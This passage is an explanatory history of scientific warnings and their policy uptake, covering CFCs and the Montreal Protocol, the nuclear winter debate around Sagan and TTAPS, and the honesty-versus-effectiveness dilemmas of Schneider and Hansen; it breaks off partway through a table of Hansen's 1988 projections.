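1. Near the ground almost nothing destroys a CFC molecule. Rain does not wash it out, and the sunlight that gets through the ozone layer is too weak to break it.
2. Over several years the winds mix some of the gas into the stratosphere. At around 25 kilometres and above, it meets stronger ultraviolet light, which splits off a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
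4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) then meets a loose oxygen atom, and the chlorine comes free again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The freed chlorine atom can return directly to step 3. Rowland estimates that each chlorine atom destroys many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it.

Waiting was dangerous because these processes were slow. If factories release an amount E each year and the gas lasts for τ years on average, the total in the air eventually levels off at E × τ. In 1974 the air held about five years' worth of production, and Molina and Rowland calculated that the gases would last 40 to 150 years. Even if output stopped growing, the total would climb to between 8 and 30 times its 1974 level. By the time anyone could measure a loss of ozone, decades of further loss would already be on the way.

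### A ban on spray cans

The paper drew almost no reaction when *Nature* published it in June 1974. It became national news only after a press conference that September, as Rowland recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987). He and Molina called for an end to the release of CFCs, and Rowland later testified before Congress and state legislatures and gave hundreds of interviews, according to *Remembering Sherry Rowland*, a tribute from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group.

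Industry accused the two chemists of exaggerating. DuPont, the largest producer, ran a full-page advertisement in 1975 asking for more facts before "a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence", and one of its senior officials called the theory "pure science fiction" (EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*). The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* ran an article accusing the chemists of being KGB agents out to destroy capitalism, according to the *New York Times* obituary of Rowland quoted by EDF, another campaign group. But the manufacturers also paid for a good deal of the research that tested the theory, which later made it harder for them to dismiss the results.

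Not all of Rowland's colleagues supported him either. New Statesman (2012) reports that hardly any university chemistry department invited him to speak for nearly a decade. James Lovelock, whose measurements of CFCs in the air had made the 1974 calculation possible, thought Rowland was going too far and asked for a "bit of British caution". But the National Academy of Sciences elected Rowland a member in 1978, and he and Molina shared a major environmental prize in 1983. Rowland had also come to the subject from another field, hot atom chemistry, the study of the reactions of unusually energetic atoms. *F. Sherwood Rowland* (Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara, 2022) describes him as a chemist who kept moving into new areas, so some colleagues may have kept their distance because of his change of field as well as his campaigning.

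According to *Frank Sherwood Rowland* in Physics Today, boycotts caused American sales of CFC hairspray and deodorant to crash long before the law required a change. Manufacturers could switch to pumps, roll-on sticks or hydrocarbon propellants, which were cheaper than CFCs.

In September 1976 a National Academy of Sciences panel backed the theory but advised the government to wait up to two years before regulating. The *New York Times* reported that scientists supported new curbs on aerosols, while the *Washington Post* reported that they opposed a ban. A month later the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would act anyway. Its commissioner weighed the negligible benefit of a spray can against a possible catastrophe and didn't think the choice was difficult. The United States banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, although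 nobody had yet detected any loss of ozone.

### The predicted loss shrinks

Spray cans accounted for about half of the world's CFC use in 1974. The other half went into refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents for cleaning electronics, and substitutes for these uses were expensive or untested. The case for restricting them rested on estimates of future ozone loss, which kept changing.

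| National Academy report | Eventual global ozone loss, if releases stayed roughly constant | US policy at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% (range 2–20%) | Agencies announce the aerosol ban |
| 1979 | About 16% | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposes a cap on other uses in 1980 |
| 1982 | 5–9% | The proposal stalls |
| 1984 | 2–4% | No new limits |

The basic theory held up throughout, but scientists revised their measurements of how fast the many reactions that release or bind chlorine occur. In 1976 chemists, Rowland among them, realised that chlorine could combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, which temporarily keeps it from reacting with ozone, and estimates of ozone loss fell. The next year, laboratory work showed that a reaction between two other trace gases was far faster than anyone had thought, and the predicted loss roughly doubled.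 Further measurements then lowered it again.

Political interest fell along with the estimates of ozone loss. The EPA did little with its 1980 proposal, DuPont wound down its search for substitutes, and CFC production, which had dropped after the aerosol bans, began to grow again. In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Richard Benedick, later the chief American negotiator, describes how the swings in the estimates helped those who argued that the science was too unsettled to act on. The falling estimates were probably not the only cause. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, disliked new regulation, and many Americans thought the aerosol ban had solved the problem.

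The panels' forecasts in the table, including the 1984 figure of 2 to 4 per cent, assumed that releases would stay flat. At 3 per cent growth a year, releases would increase tenfold in 78 years. In 2009, NASA scientists simulated a world in which emissions kept growing steadily, and in their simulation about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

### The hole, the treaty and the cause, in that order

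In March 1985 twenty countries and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly 40 per cent since the early 1970s.

No model had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. Molina and Rowland had admitted in 1974 that chemists knew essentially nothing about how chlorine might react on particles in the stratosphere, and the hole turned out to depend on those reactions. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of wind traps very cold air in which thin clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that destroy ozone when the sun returns in spring. The Academy's panels had disagreed by a few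 percentage points about how much ozone would be lost over many decades, and all of them had left out the process that was already removing much of the ozone over Antarctica.

Early in 1986 NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme and several other agencies published a joint assessment by about 150 scientists. The scientists found that the amounts of the two main CFCs in the air had nearly doubled in ten years, and that releases at the 1980 rate would eventually remove about 9 per cent of the world's ozone. That September the American producers and users of CFCs, who had fought regulation for years, said they would accept an international limit on growth. DuPont added that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

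Delegates signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it in stages to half that level by the end of the century. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply.

When the treaty was signed, scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole. Some blamed chlorine, others a change in the movement of the air, and others the solar cycle. A NASA-led expedition was flying research aircraft into the hole from southern Chile while the delegates talked. On 30 September, two weeks after the signing, it announced its first results, which showed that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide was high.

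The last steps came within three weeks in March 1988:

- On 4 March DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, turned down a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, writing that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts.
- On 14 March the Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to none.
- On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists, concluded that chlorine from CFCs was the main cause of the hole. It also found that ozone over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent since 1969.
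- On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out its production.

DuPont changed its position twice. It accepted limits on CFCs in 1986, before scientists knew what caused the ozone hole. In 1988, nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

### Which explanation fits the dates?

Several of the features that people cite when they want to copy the ozone success were present for years before governments agreed on anything. People usually cite one or two, so it helps to ask which were present at each step.

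| | US aerosol ban, 1978 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Full phase-out, agreed 1990–92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured ozone loss | No | Yes, cause disputed | Yes, cause settled |
| Fear of skin cancer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Substitutes | Cheap and on sale | Known but not on sale | Close to market |
| Joint international assessment | No | Yes | Yes |
| A treaty to tighten | No | No | Yes |

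Benedick denies that the hole was the reason for the treaty. He says the negotiators deliberately left it out of their discussions because nobody could explain it, and he calls the treaty precautionary, based on predictions. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann, in *Transnational Environmental Policy* (2001), gives the hole a much larger role. He argues that scientists were nowhere near a consensus in 1987, so consensus can't have produced the agreement, and that the hole had given everyone a sense of crisis.

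The two accounts can be reconciled. Delegates could keep the ozone hole out of the formal talks and still have it in mind, especially after satellite pictures of it had been on television. Rowland seems to have leaned towards Grundmann's view. In a 1999 Times Higher Education interview, *A warm weather warning*, he feared that governments would again act only after a crisis. But the hole cannot explain the aerosol ban, so some kinds of action don't require a visible disaster. A prediction may be enough when the substitute costs less, as it did for spray cans.

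Fear of skin cancer was a major reason the treaty won support in the United States. The EPA estimated that unchecked CFC growth would cause more than 150 million extra cases among Americans born before 2075, and over three million deaths. When newspapers reported in 1987 that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, preferred hats and sunglasses to a treaty, the ridicule helped the treaty's supporters. The treaty also made unusually good economic sense for the United States. The economist Scott Barrett, using EPA figures, put the American benefits of the protocol at about $3.6 trillion and the costs at $21 billion. Even if no other country had joined, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion. Few countries would gain from cutting carbon dioxide on their own. Yet Europeans get skin cancer too, and the British and French governments resisted deep cuts until late in the negotiations.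 The threat of skin cancer made action popular in the United States, where people had already been arguing about the issue for a decade, but had much less effect elsewhere.

The threat of American rules explains why CFC makers stopped blocking regulation in 1986 better than their small number does. The Natural Resources Defense Council had sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to follow up the aerosol ban, and the settlement required the agency to decide on further controls by 1987. American companies that expected restrictions at home had good reason to want the same restrictions on their European competitors. It also helped that a couple of dozen companies made almost all the CFCs, with DuPont alone supplying about a quarter, but there were just as few companies in the years when they blocked regulation, and their small number made that opposition easy to organise.

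Substitutes were not ready either. DuPont had identified promising alternatives to CFCs in the 1970s but stopped developing them around 1980, when the political pressure eased, because they would have cost several times as much. It resumed the work when regulation looked likely. Some critics suspect that DuPont backed the treaty to create a market for its new products. That may be partly true of 1988, but it doesn't fit well with the company's refusal earlier that same month.

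Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), puts more weight on the assessments. Before 1986 each government could quote its own experts, and British officials had less alarming reports than the Americans did. The joint assessment took away that option, and it focused on the growth in emissions rather than the latest small change in the estimated speed of a chemical reaction. Parson also shows how panels of engineers, many from companies that used CFCs, told governments after 1987 which uses of CFCs could end and how soon. The panels kept finding that industry could move faster than it had thought. Parson's explanation fits the dates better than most rival explanations, because the joint assessment was new in 1986 and the industry made its first concession within the year. It does not explain why the American government wanted a strong treaty, which owed more to the earlier public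 campaign.

If the treaty had stayed as the delegates signed it in 1987, though, hardly anyone would now call it a success. Halving CFC releases only halves the level at which the gas settles in the air, and on the 1974 figures that would still have been 4 to 15 times the 1974 level. The treaty succeeded because it required governments to review the limits against new scientific assessments at least every four years, so the delegates didn't need to settle the science before signing. A two-thirds vote was enough to tighten limits on gases the treaty already covered, without every parliament having to ratify the change. Through these reviews, the parties agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 to bring the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Trade restrictions made it costly for countries to stay outside the treaty, and a fund set up in 1990 helped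 poorer countries pay for the change.

### Recovery so far

According to the Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty's members, countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the fund to cover 2027 to 2029. The amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has been falling since about 2000.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly and unevenly. The 2025 Antarctic hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of polar wind. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger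 if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

The treaty's scientists still publish a joint assessment every four years, and the full 2026 report is due at the end of the year. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies stayed in place (WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). But the treaty exempts CFCs and similar gases that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, and more of these gases leak than its drafters expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that these leaks, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay full recovery by up to a decade.

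## Why did the nuclear winter warning draw a backlash?

Molina and Rowland published their ozone paper about three months before they held a press conference. The five scientists who warned of nuclear winter in 1983 went to the public first. On 30 October one of them, the astronomer Carl Sagan, wrote in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, that smoke from burning cities could freeze much of the Northern Hemisphere and might even end the human species. The scientific paper followed almost eight weeks later. Sagan was already famous for his television series *Cosmos*, and according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, people's feelings about him influenced what they thought of the theory.

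### From burning cities to frozen fields

The nuclear winter theory began as a by-product of research on ozone. In 1982 the editors of the environmental journal *Ambio* asked the chemist Paul Crutzen what a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere. *Nuclear winter* (Martin, 1988) recounts that Crutzen and his colleague John Birks found that a war would do little damage to the ozone layer, because the superpowers had been replacing their biggest bombs with smaller ones. While working on the problem, they happened to think about smoke, and quick calculations showed that it could block much of the sunlight.

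Sagan's work on nuclear winter grew out of the study of Mars. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived there in 1971, a dust storm covered the whole planet. The dust warmed the upper air and cooled the ground beneath it, as Sagan (1983) explained in *Nuclear Winter*, an article in *Parade*. He and his colleagues Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack, known as TTAPS after their initials, applied the methods used to study the storm to nuclear war. In their baseline case, the two superpowers exploded 5,000 megatons (a megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT), a fifth of it on cities and industry. About a month later, land temperatures had fallen to roughly minus 20°C.

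Three physicists at Johns Hopkins University, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, break the theory into a chain of steps, each with its own uncertainties:

| Step | What would happen | What scientists have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| War | Each side fires some of its weapons | How many, how powerful, and how many hit cities |
| Fire | Heat from the explosions ignites buildings, fuel stores and forests | How much there is to burn, and whether the fires merge into a firestorm |
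| Smoke | Some of the burning material becomes black soot, which absorbs sunlight | How much soot each kind of fuel gives off |
| Lofting | Hot air, and then sunlight heating the soot, carry it upwards | How much the rain washes out first, and how high the rest climbs |
| Cooling | The soot spreads around the world and shades the ground | How long it stays up, and how far the oceans soften the cold |

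How long the cold would last depends most on how much soot rises into the stratosphere. Rain clears smoke out of the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but hardly any rain falls in the stratosphere, so soot there can stay for years.

Errors in the early steps multiply. TTAPS estimated the smoke by multiplying the area on fire by the fuel per square metre, the share of the fuel that burns and the share of the burned fuel that becomes smoke. If each of these four numbers could be off by a factor of two, the estimate could be off by a factor of 16 in either direction.

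TTAPS also used a one-dimensional model. It treated the entire hemisphere as a single column of air, with sunlight averaged over the year, so it had no seasons and no winds carrying warmth from the sea to the land. The smoke formed an even layer from the start, whereas real smoke would start in patches and take a week or two to spread around the world. Assuming an even layer exaggerates the darkness. The share of direct sunlight that gets through smoke of thickness τ is e^(−τ), so if τ is 3 everywhere, about 5 per cent gets through. If the same smoke covers only half the area at double the thickness, almost none gets through there, but the other half is in full sun and the average is about 50 per cent.

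Sagan knew the model's limits and described them in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, a journal that officials read. He reported preliminary estimates that winds would reduce the cooling by some 30 per cent, but said he had ignored this correction "to provide a small margin of safety". He also ignored two effects that might have made the cold last longer. Engineers add a margin of safety to make a bridge stronger than it needs to be, but adding one to a forecast gives readers a figure more extreme than the best estimate.

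### Publicity before publication

The announcement took most of a year to organise:

- From 22 to 26 April 1983, almost 100 scientists examined the findings at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The same month, the organisers of a later public conference hired a public relations agency for a campaign that eventually cost $100,000, according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter*, a critical article from 1985 by the physician Howard Maccabee.
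- On 30 October, Sagan's article appeared in *Parade*, which reached more than 10 million Americans.
- On 31 October and 1 November, Sagan and others presented the findings at the public conference in Washington, with a television link to scientists in Moscow.
- On 23 December, *Science* published the TTAPS paper, along with a second paper by Paul Ehrlich and 19 other scientists on what the cold and dark would do to living things.
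- Sagan's essay came out in the Winter 1983–84 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. He had written it while the *Science* papers were still in press.

In the essay, Sagan put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union had close to 50,000 between them. He called it an "apparently inescapable conclusion" that they should cut their arsenals below the threshold as fast as possible.

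Critics and defenders gave different accounts of the peer review. Sagan told *Parade*'s readers that more than 100 scientists had carefully scrutinised the results, while Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, later charged that TTAPS had sidestepped peer review. Seitz was wrong to suggest that nobody had checked the work. *Science* had accepted the paper by the time Sagan went public, according to Smithsonian magazine, and comments from other scientists had changed it. Michael MacCracken, a climate modeller at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, told Martin that the draft had a baseline war of 10,000 megatons. After receiving comments, TTAPS corrected a twofold error in the density of the smoke and halved the size of the war, which left the predicted cold unchanged. This could be taken as a sign that the result was sturdy, though a suspicious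 reader might wonder whether the group had chosen the size of the war to produce that temperature.

The better complaint was that the conclusions appeared in *Parade* eight weeks before the paper appeared in *Science*. Most scientists heard them on television, or from journalists asking for comment, before they could read how TTAPS had reached them.

Sagan thought he needed the publicity because some officials in the Reagan administration believed a nuclear war could be won. The evidence from two earlier episodes is mixed. In the mid-1970s, scientists found that nuclear war could badly damage the ozone layer, but they ran no media campaign. Martin notes that newspapers paid little attention, partly because the peace movement was weak. But Congress held a hearing on Crutzen and Birks's smoke paper in September 1982, more than a year before the *Parade* article. Scientists could therefore reach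 politicians without a publicity campaign, although they would never have reached 10 million households that way.

### Worst cases

Critics accused TTAPS of choosing the assumptions that gave the most frightening results, and the numbers support them on one important point. Sagan told *Parade*'s readers that even a 100-megaton war, using less than 1 per cent of the world's arsenals, could bring cold and dark almost as severe as the 5,000-megaton war. The scenario had 1,000 bombs, all exploding over cities, though many people took it to mean 100 bombs on 100 cities. The notes to the *Foreign Affairs* essay also show that TTAPS assumed 3.3 per cent of the material burned in city centres would become smoke in the small war, against 1.1 per cent in the large one. This difference is part of the reason the small war looked nearly as bad.

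This mattered for policy because Sagan's call for deep cuts rested on a low threshold. Later researchers rejected or qualified the idea of a sharp threshold.

The biologists, Ehrlich and his colleagues, went further, basing their paper on a "severe" war of 10,000 megatons and concluding that they could not rule out human extinction. Martin points out that extinction appears only in the paper's summary and conclusion, with no explanation of how everybody would die. He offers Tasmania as a test of the claim, since it is a Southern Hemisphere island with hydroelectric power, a modest population and many sheep. At the Washington conference, Ehrlich said that after a full-scale war "you can kiss the Northern Hemisphere good-bye", and that there was no need to wait for more research.

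Sagan was more careful than Ehrlich. He told *Parade*'s readers that his group might have left something out and that the effects might be milder than it had calculated. But he gave them a temperature of minus 25°C. In its abstract, *Nuclear winter*, the TTAPS paper in *Science*, gave a range of minus 15 to minus 25°C and called the results "necessarily imprecise".

TTAPS and their critics were partly answering different questions. Sagan and Ehrlich asked whether a catastrophe was possible, since with billions of lives at stake even a modest chance would be intolerable, while most of their critics asked what was most likely. Both questions are reasonable, but a calculation designed to answer the first will look like exaggeration to anyone asking the second.

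### Whose agenda?

Sagan had campaigned against the arms race before 1983 and helped write the passage on nuclear weapons in President Carter's farewell address, so his opponents concluded that he had found the science he was looking for. Yet Smithsonian magazine reports that he contributed relatively little of the research. His main contribution was political help. Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at a NASA laboratory whose director was afraid of angering the Reagan administration, and Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections. Sagan then became the public face of the theory and took most of the abuse, including from the columnist William F. Buckley, who called him "so arrogant he might have been confused with, well, me".

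The opponents had interests too. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb and a leading figure at Livermore, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that Teller did not dispute that the climate might cool, but argued that no one knew enough to say whether it would. Teller was also promoting the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles, which would look much less useful if a few hundred warheads could get through and ruin the climate.

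Jonathan Katz, a physicist, was harder to dismiss because he had served on a National Research Council panel that reviewed the theory in December 1984. The panel found that severe cooling was a real possibility but that the uncertainties were enormous. When Sagan treated the review as an endorsement, Katz wrote to the *New York Times* that the problem needed more research and did "not need partisans claiming that it is settled".

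The quarrel got uglier in 1986, when Seitz attacked the theory in *The National Interest* and the *Wall Street Journal*, quoting eminent physicists who had supposedly mocked it in private. Martin wrote to ask them if the quotations were accurate. Freeman Dyson didn't believe he had said what Seitz reported, and Richard Feynman couldn't remember. Katz confirmed that he had called the theory humbug. Victor Weisskopf did not recall calling the science "terrible" but thought "unreliable" was fair. TTAPS replied by belittling Seitz. Turco described him as a stock investment consultant who had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed paper, but Martin found that both claims were apparently untrue.

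Scouras and colleagues conclude that experts' views on nuclear winter closely follow their views on nuclear weapons. Many of these experts had also taken the same sides in earlier debates about environmental catastrophe. Ehrlich had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb*, while John Maddox, the sceptical editor of *Nature*, had long attacked people who predicted environmental disaster. This pattern doesn't show who was right about the smoke, but it does mean that agreement among ten experts was weaker evidence than ten independent opinions would have been. It also gave politicians who noticed it an excuse to ignore all the experts.

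That is why a reappraisal from within the field did more damage than Teller could. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider (later known for his remarks on honesty and effectiveness) were climate modellers who had done important early work on the theory. They used three-dimensional models with winds, oceans and seasons, and found much milder cooling. In summer 1986 they wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the chance of a global apocalypse was now vanishingly low. People began to speak of a "nuclear autumn".

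Thompson and Schneider objected when critics treated this as a refutation, with good reason, since even a merely cold summer can destroy a harvest. Turco (1986) cited a series of new studies in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, and an international scientific committee concluded that more people might die in countries outside the war than in those fighting it, mostly from hunger. Models from the early 1990s again showed land temperatures falling by an average of 10 to 20°C.

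Sagan probably could not have avoided all of the backlash by waiting for *Science* to publish first. Rowland published before going public and was careful about his evidence, and a trade magazine still printed the accusation that he worked for the KGB. Sagan was asking for a much bigger change than an end to spray cans, and the people who built and planned for nuclear weapons would have fought him even if he had published first. But the publicity campaign and the choice of worst cases drew avoidable criticism from scientists with no stake in the weapons.

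### The fires in Kuwait

In January 1991, with war approaching in the Persian Gulf, Iraq threatened to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. He compared the possible effect to the 1815 eruption of Tambora, an Indonesian volcano, which led to the "year without a summer". On ABC's *Nightline* the physicist Fred Singer, a long-standing critic of the theory, predicted that the smoke would stay low and rain would soon wash it out.

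Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells, and Singer's forecast proved much more accurate than Sagan's. Under the plume it was dark at noon, and temperatures around the Gulf fell by several degrees, but little smoke reached the stratosphere and Asia's harvests did not suffer. The atmospheric scientists Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, who studied the plume from aircraft, reported in *Science* in 1992 that the fires gave off fewer particles than expected, and that the smoke was less black, stayed lower and disappeared sooner. In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), Sagan listed the forecast among his mistakes and admitted that he had not stressed the uncertainty enough.

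The Kuwait oil fires were a poor test of nuclear winter as a whole. They produced about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, or a little over a million tonnes a year, whereas Sagan's rough threshold was 100 million tonnes of smoke, nearly all at once. Hundreds of separate well fires also don't make a firestorm. But Sagan had expected the sun to heat the black smoke and lift it, as the theory predicted would happen after a nuclear war, and in Kuwait this did not happen on a significant scale. It did happen with smoke from huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20, which reached the stratosphere and kept climbing as the sun warmed it.

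### Did the warning change nuclear policy?

Washington certainly paid attention. Congress held several hearings, ordered the Secretary of Defense to report on the subject in 1985, and then asked for the report to be redone. It also required the government to seek joint studies with the Soviet Union. By the standard of policy uptake, though, these were only preliminaries. Sagan had asked for arsenals below the threshold, and almost everybody else in power found that the theory supported what they already wanted:

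- The Pentagon accepted that severe cooling was possible and said that this only strengthened the case for preventing war through deterrence. *Nature* summed up the position in a headline as "so what?"
- Reagan told the *New York Times* in February 1985 that if a single volcano could take away a summer, a nuclear exchange would be far worse. He used nuclear winter as an argument for his missile shield.
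- Soviet officials declared the theory proven and told the Americans to accept Soviet arms control proposals. Leon Goure, a political scientist, told Congress that he saw no public sign of any change in Soviet strategy or civil defence.
- The Australian government argued that since a nuclear winter would reach Australia anyway, there was nothing to gain by closing the American bases there.

Maccabee, who had led Doctors for Disaster Preparedness, thought the theory was an argument for more shelters and for accurate new weapons aimed away from cities. None of these readings seems illogical. If burning cities cause the cold, a country can reduce the risk by having fewer bombs, aiming them elsewhere or trying to shoot down the enemy's.

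Scouras and colleagues found "no definitive evidence" that the nuclear winter theory had a significant effect on the arms reductions of the late 1980s. The best evidence that it did comes from Mikhail Gorbachev. According to *Smithsonian* magazine, he told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. In a 2000 interview with *Salon*, he said that Russian and American scientists' models had been a great stimulus to act. The journalist Andrew Revkin, who had covered the theory in the 1980s, told *The World* that Gorbachev "embraced nuclear winter". Martin, writing while Gorbachev was still in power, also thought that Soviet scientists close to Gorbachev had used the theory to influence his disarmament proposals.

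Gorbachev was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to flatter an American astronomer twelve years later. But he also had a failing economy that could not support the arms race, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had shown him what radiation could do. Leaders tend to remember their nobler reasons for a decision more clearly than the others. The treaty terms also count against a strong effect. The START treaty of 1991 allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, or 12,000 in total, which is six times the top of Sagan's range. At most, the evidence supports the claim that nuclear winter helped persuade one leader who already had strong reasons to disarm.

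The warning may also have changed few minds among the public. As Martin observes, most people already thought a nuclear war would kill nearly everyone.

### The argument since 2007

Research almost stopped in the mid-1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. It revived in 2007, when Toon, the climatologist Alan Robock and their colleagues modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They found that the world would cool by about 1.25°C for several years, with about 10 per cent less rain and snow. They also returned to a war between the United States and Russia, using modern models that included oceans and many layers of atmosphere. In these simulations, the average global temperature fell by 7 to 8°C, and rain and snow by 45 per cent, for years. This cooling is less sudden than the deep freeze in *Parade*, but it lasts much longer. Ross notes that Robock's group compared it to the coldest part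 of the last Ice Age.

In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, used an India–Pakistan war scenario and climate model that Toon and Robock's group had used, but got a very different result, with no nuclear winter in any simulation. The groups disagreed mainly about how much there is to burn in a South Asian city and whether the fires would become a firestorm, and therefore about how high the soot would rise. Robock and Toon replied that Los Alamos had modelled a fire that was not typical of a densely populated city.

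Scientists at Livermore, the other main weapons laboratory, then ran the scenario. Scouras and colleagues report that the Livermore team found more cooling than Los Alamos had, but for a shorter time than Robock's group had. Ross sees the whole dispute as a split between independent scientists and weapons laboratories that benefit from an aggressive nuclear strategy. The Livermore result doesn't fit that account very well, since a weapons laboratory's findings fell between those of the two sides.

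In June 2025 the National Academies published a review that Congress had ordered in 2021. According to Ross, the committee found broad agreement that the world would cool substantially if large amounts of soot reached the upper atmosphere, but no agreement on whether that much soot would get there. It judged the uncertainties too great to say how a given war would affect the climate, and mostly avoided ranking the rival studies. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

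## Is it worse to overstate a danger or to understate it?

Stephen Schneider, one of the two modellers behind "nuclear autumn", is better known for a remark about climate change. In an interview published in *Discover* in October 1989, he described two conflicting duties. Scientists owe people the whole truth, with all its doubts and caveats, but those who also want to prevent a disaster need public support, and that takes news coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements," he said, adding that scientists also had to say little about any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, which he hoped meant "being both".

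Opponents quoted the middle of this passage for years and usually left out the end. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further in *APS News*, the American Physical Society's newspaper, by attributing to Schneider a sentence he had never said, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". *The Economist* used Schneider's real words against him while defending Bjørn Lomborg's book *The Skeptical Environmentalist*. According to *sorry stephen* (Loder, 2010), the magazine wrote that such an attitude "militates not just against good policy but against the truth". Its quotation left out the sentences about telling the whole truth and about the double bind.

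Schneider replied to Simon that he had been complaining about sound bites, which leave no time for caveats, and had never recommended exaggeration. He suggested that scientists look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and that they publish the details in articles and books where anyone who hears the short version can check it. He also wanted them to tell audiences that the odds of a disaster are a scientific question, but how to respond is a choice about values.

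Simon's version was false, but the full quotation is still open to some criticism. Schneider did say "we have to", and his hope that scientists can be both honest and effective doesn't help them decide what to leave out when a reporter gives them only ten seconds.

### What Hansen was 99 per cent sure of

James Hansen, who ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, had faced that choice the year before, when he testified to a Senate committee on 23 June 1988 during a heatwave and a severe drought. In his statement (Hansen 1988, in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*), he expressed 99 per cent confidence in only one claim, that the warming of the previous 30 years was a real trend and not a chance fluctuation. The world was about 0.4°C warmer than its 1950–80 average, which was about three times the standard deviation of its year-to-year temperature (0.13°C). Chance alone should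 produce a departure that large less than once in a hundred times.

This calculation makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't identify the cause. Hansen relied on other evidence to attribute the warming to greenhouse gases. The warming was about as large as his model predicted from those gases, and the upper atmosphere was cooling while the ground warmed, as the theory requires. He claimed "a high degree of confidence" in that attribution, without giving a number, and said the more detailed signs were only beginning to emerge.

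Reporters merged the two claims. A 1988 story in the Press Herald reported only a 1 per cent chance that Hansen was wrong to blame man-made gases. Craig (2008), in Columbia University's own magazine, described him as 99 per cent certain that pollution was already causing droughts.

In *1988*, a draft chapter of a memoir, Hansen (2021) admits to one mistake. He had told the senators that his model tended to produce hot, dry conditions in the Midwest and Southeast, although it was too crude for regional forecasts. Jerome Namias, the most respected weather forecaster in the country, was furious. A colleague asked Hansen for a written clarification to read out at the National Academy of Sciences. Hansen refused, partly because an admission of even a small flaw might reach the newspapers and cast doubt on everything else. He did better on television three days after the hearing, when he used the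 kind of metaphor that Schneider recommended. He had two large dice, one for the climate of 1951–80, with two red sides for hot summers, and one for the end of the century, with four red sides.

Many colleagues thought Hansen had spoken too soon. On the morning of the hearing Ichtiaque Rasool, a senior NASA scientist, told a meeting that "no respectable scientist" would say that anyone had already detected man-made warming. Later work supports Hansen. RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, compared the temperature record with simulations that included only natural influences and found that temperatures had been outside the natural range since about 1978. It adds that, on the evidence available in 1988, Hansen was "going out on a little bit of a limb".

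Hansen also presented three projections, each with a different growth rate for greenhouse gases. The annual update in RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* sets them beside the measured warming:

| | Assumption | Warming per decade since 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | Fast growth in greenhouse gases | 0.35°C |
| Scenario B | Slower growth | 0.29°C |
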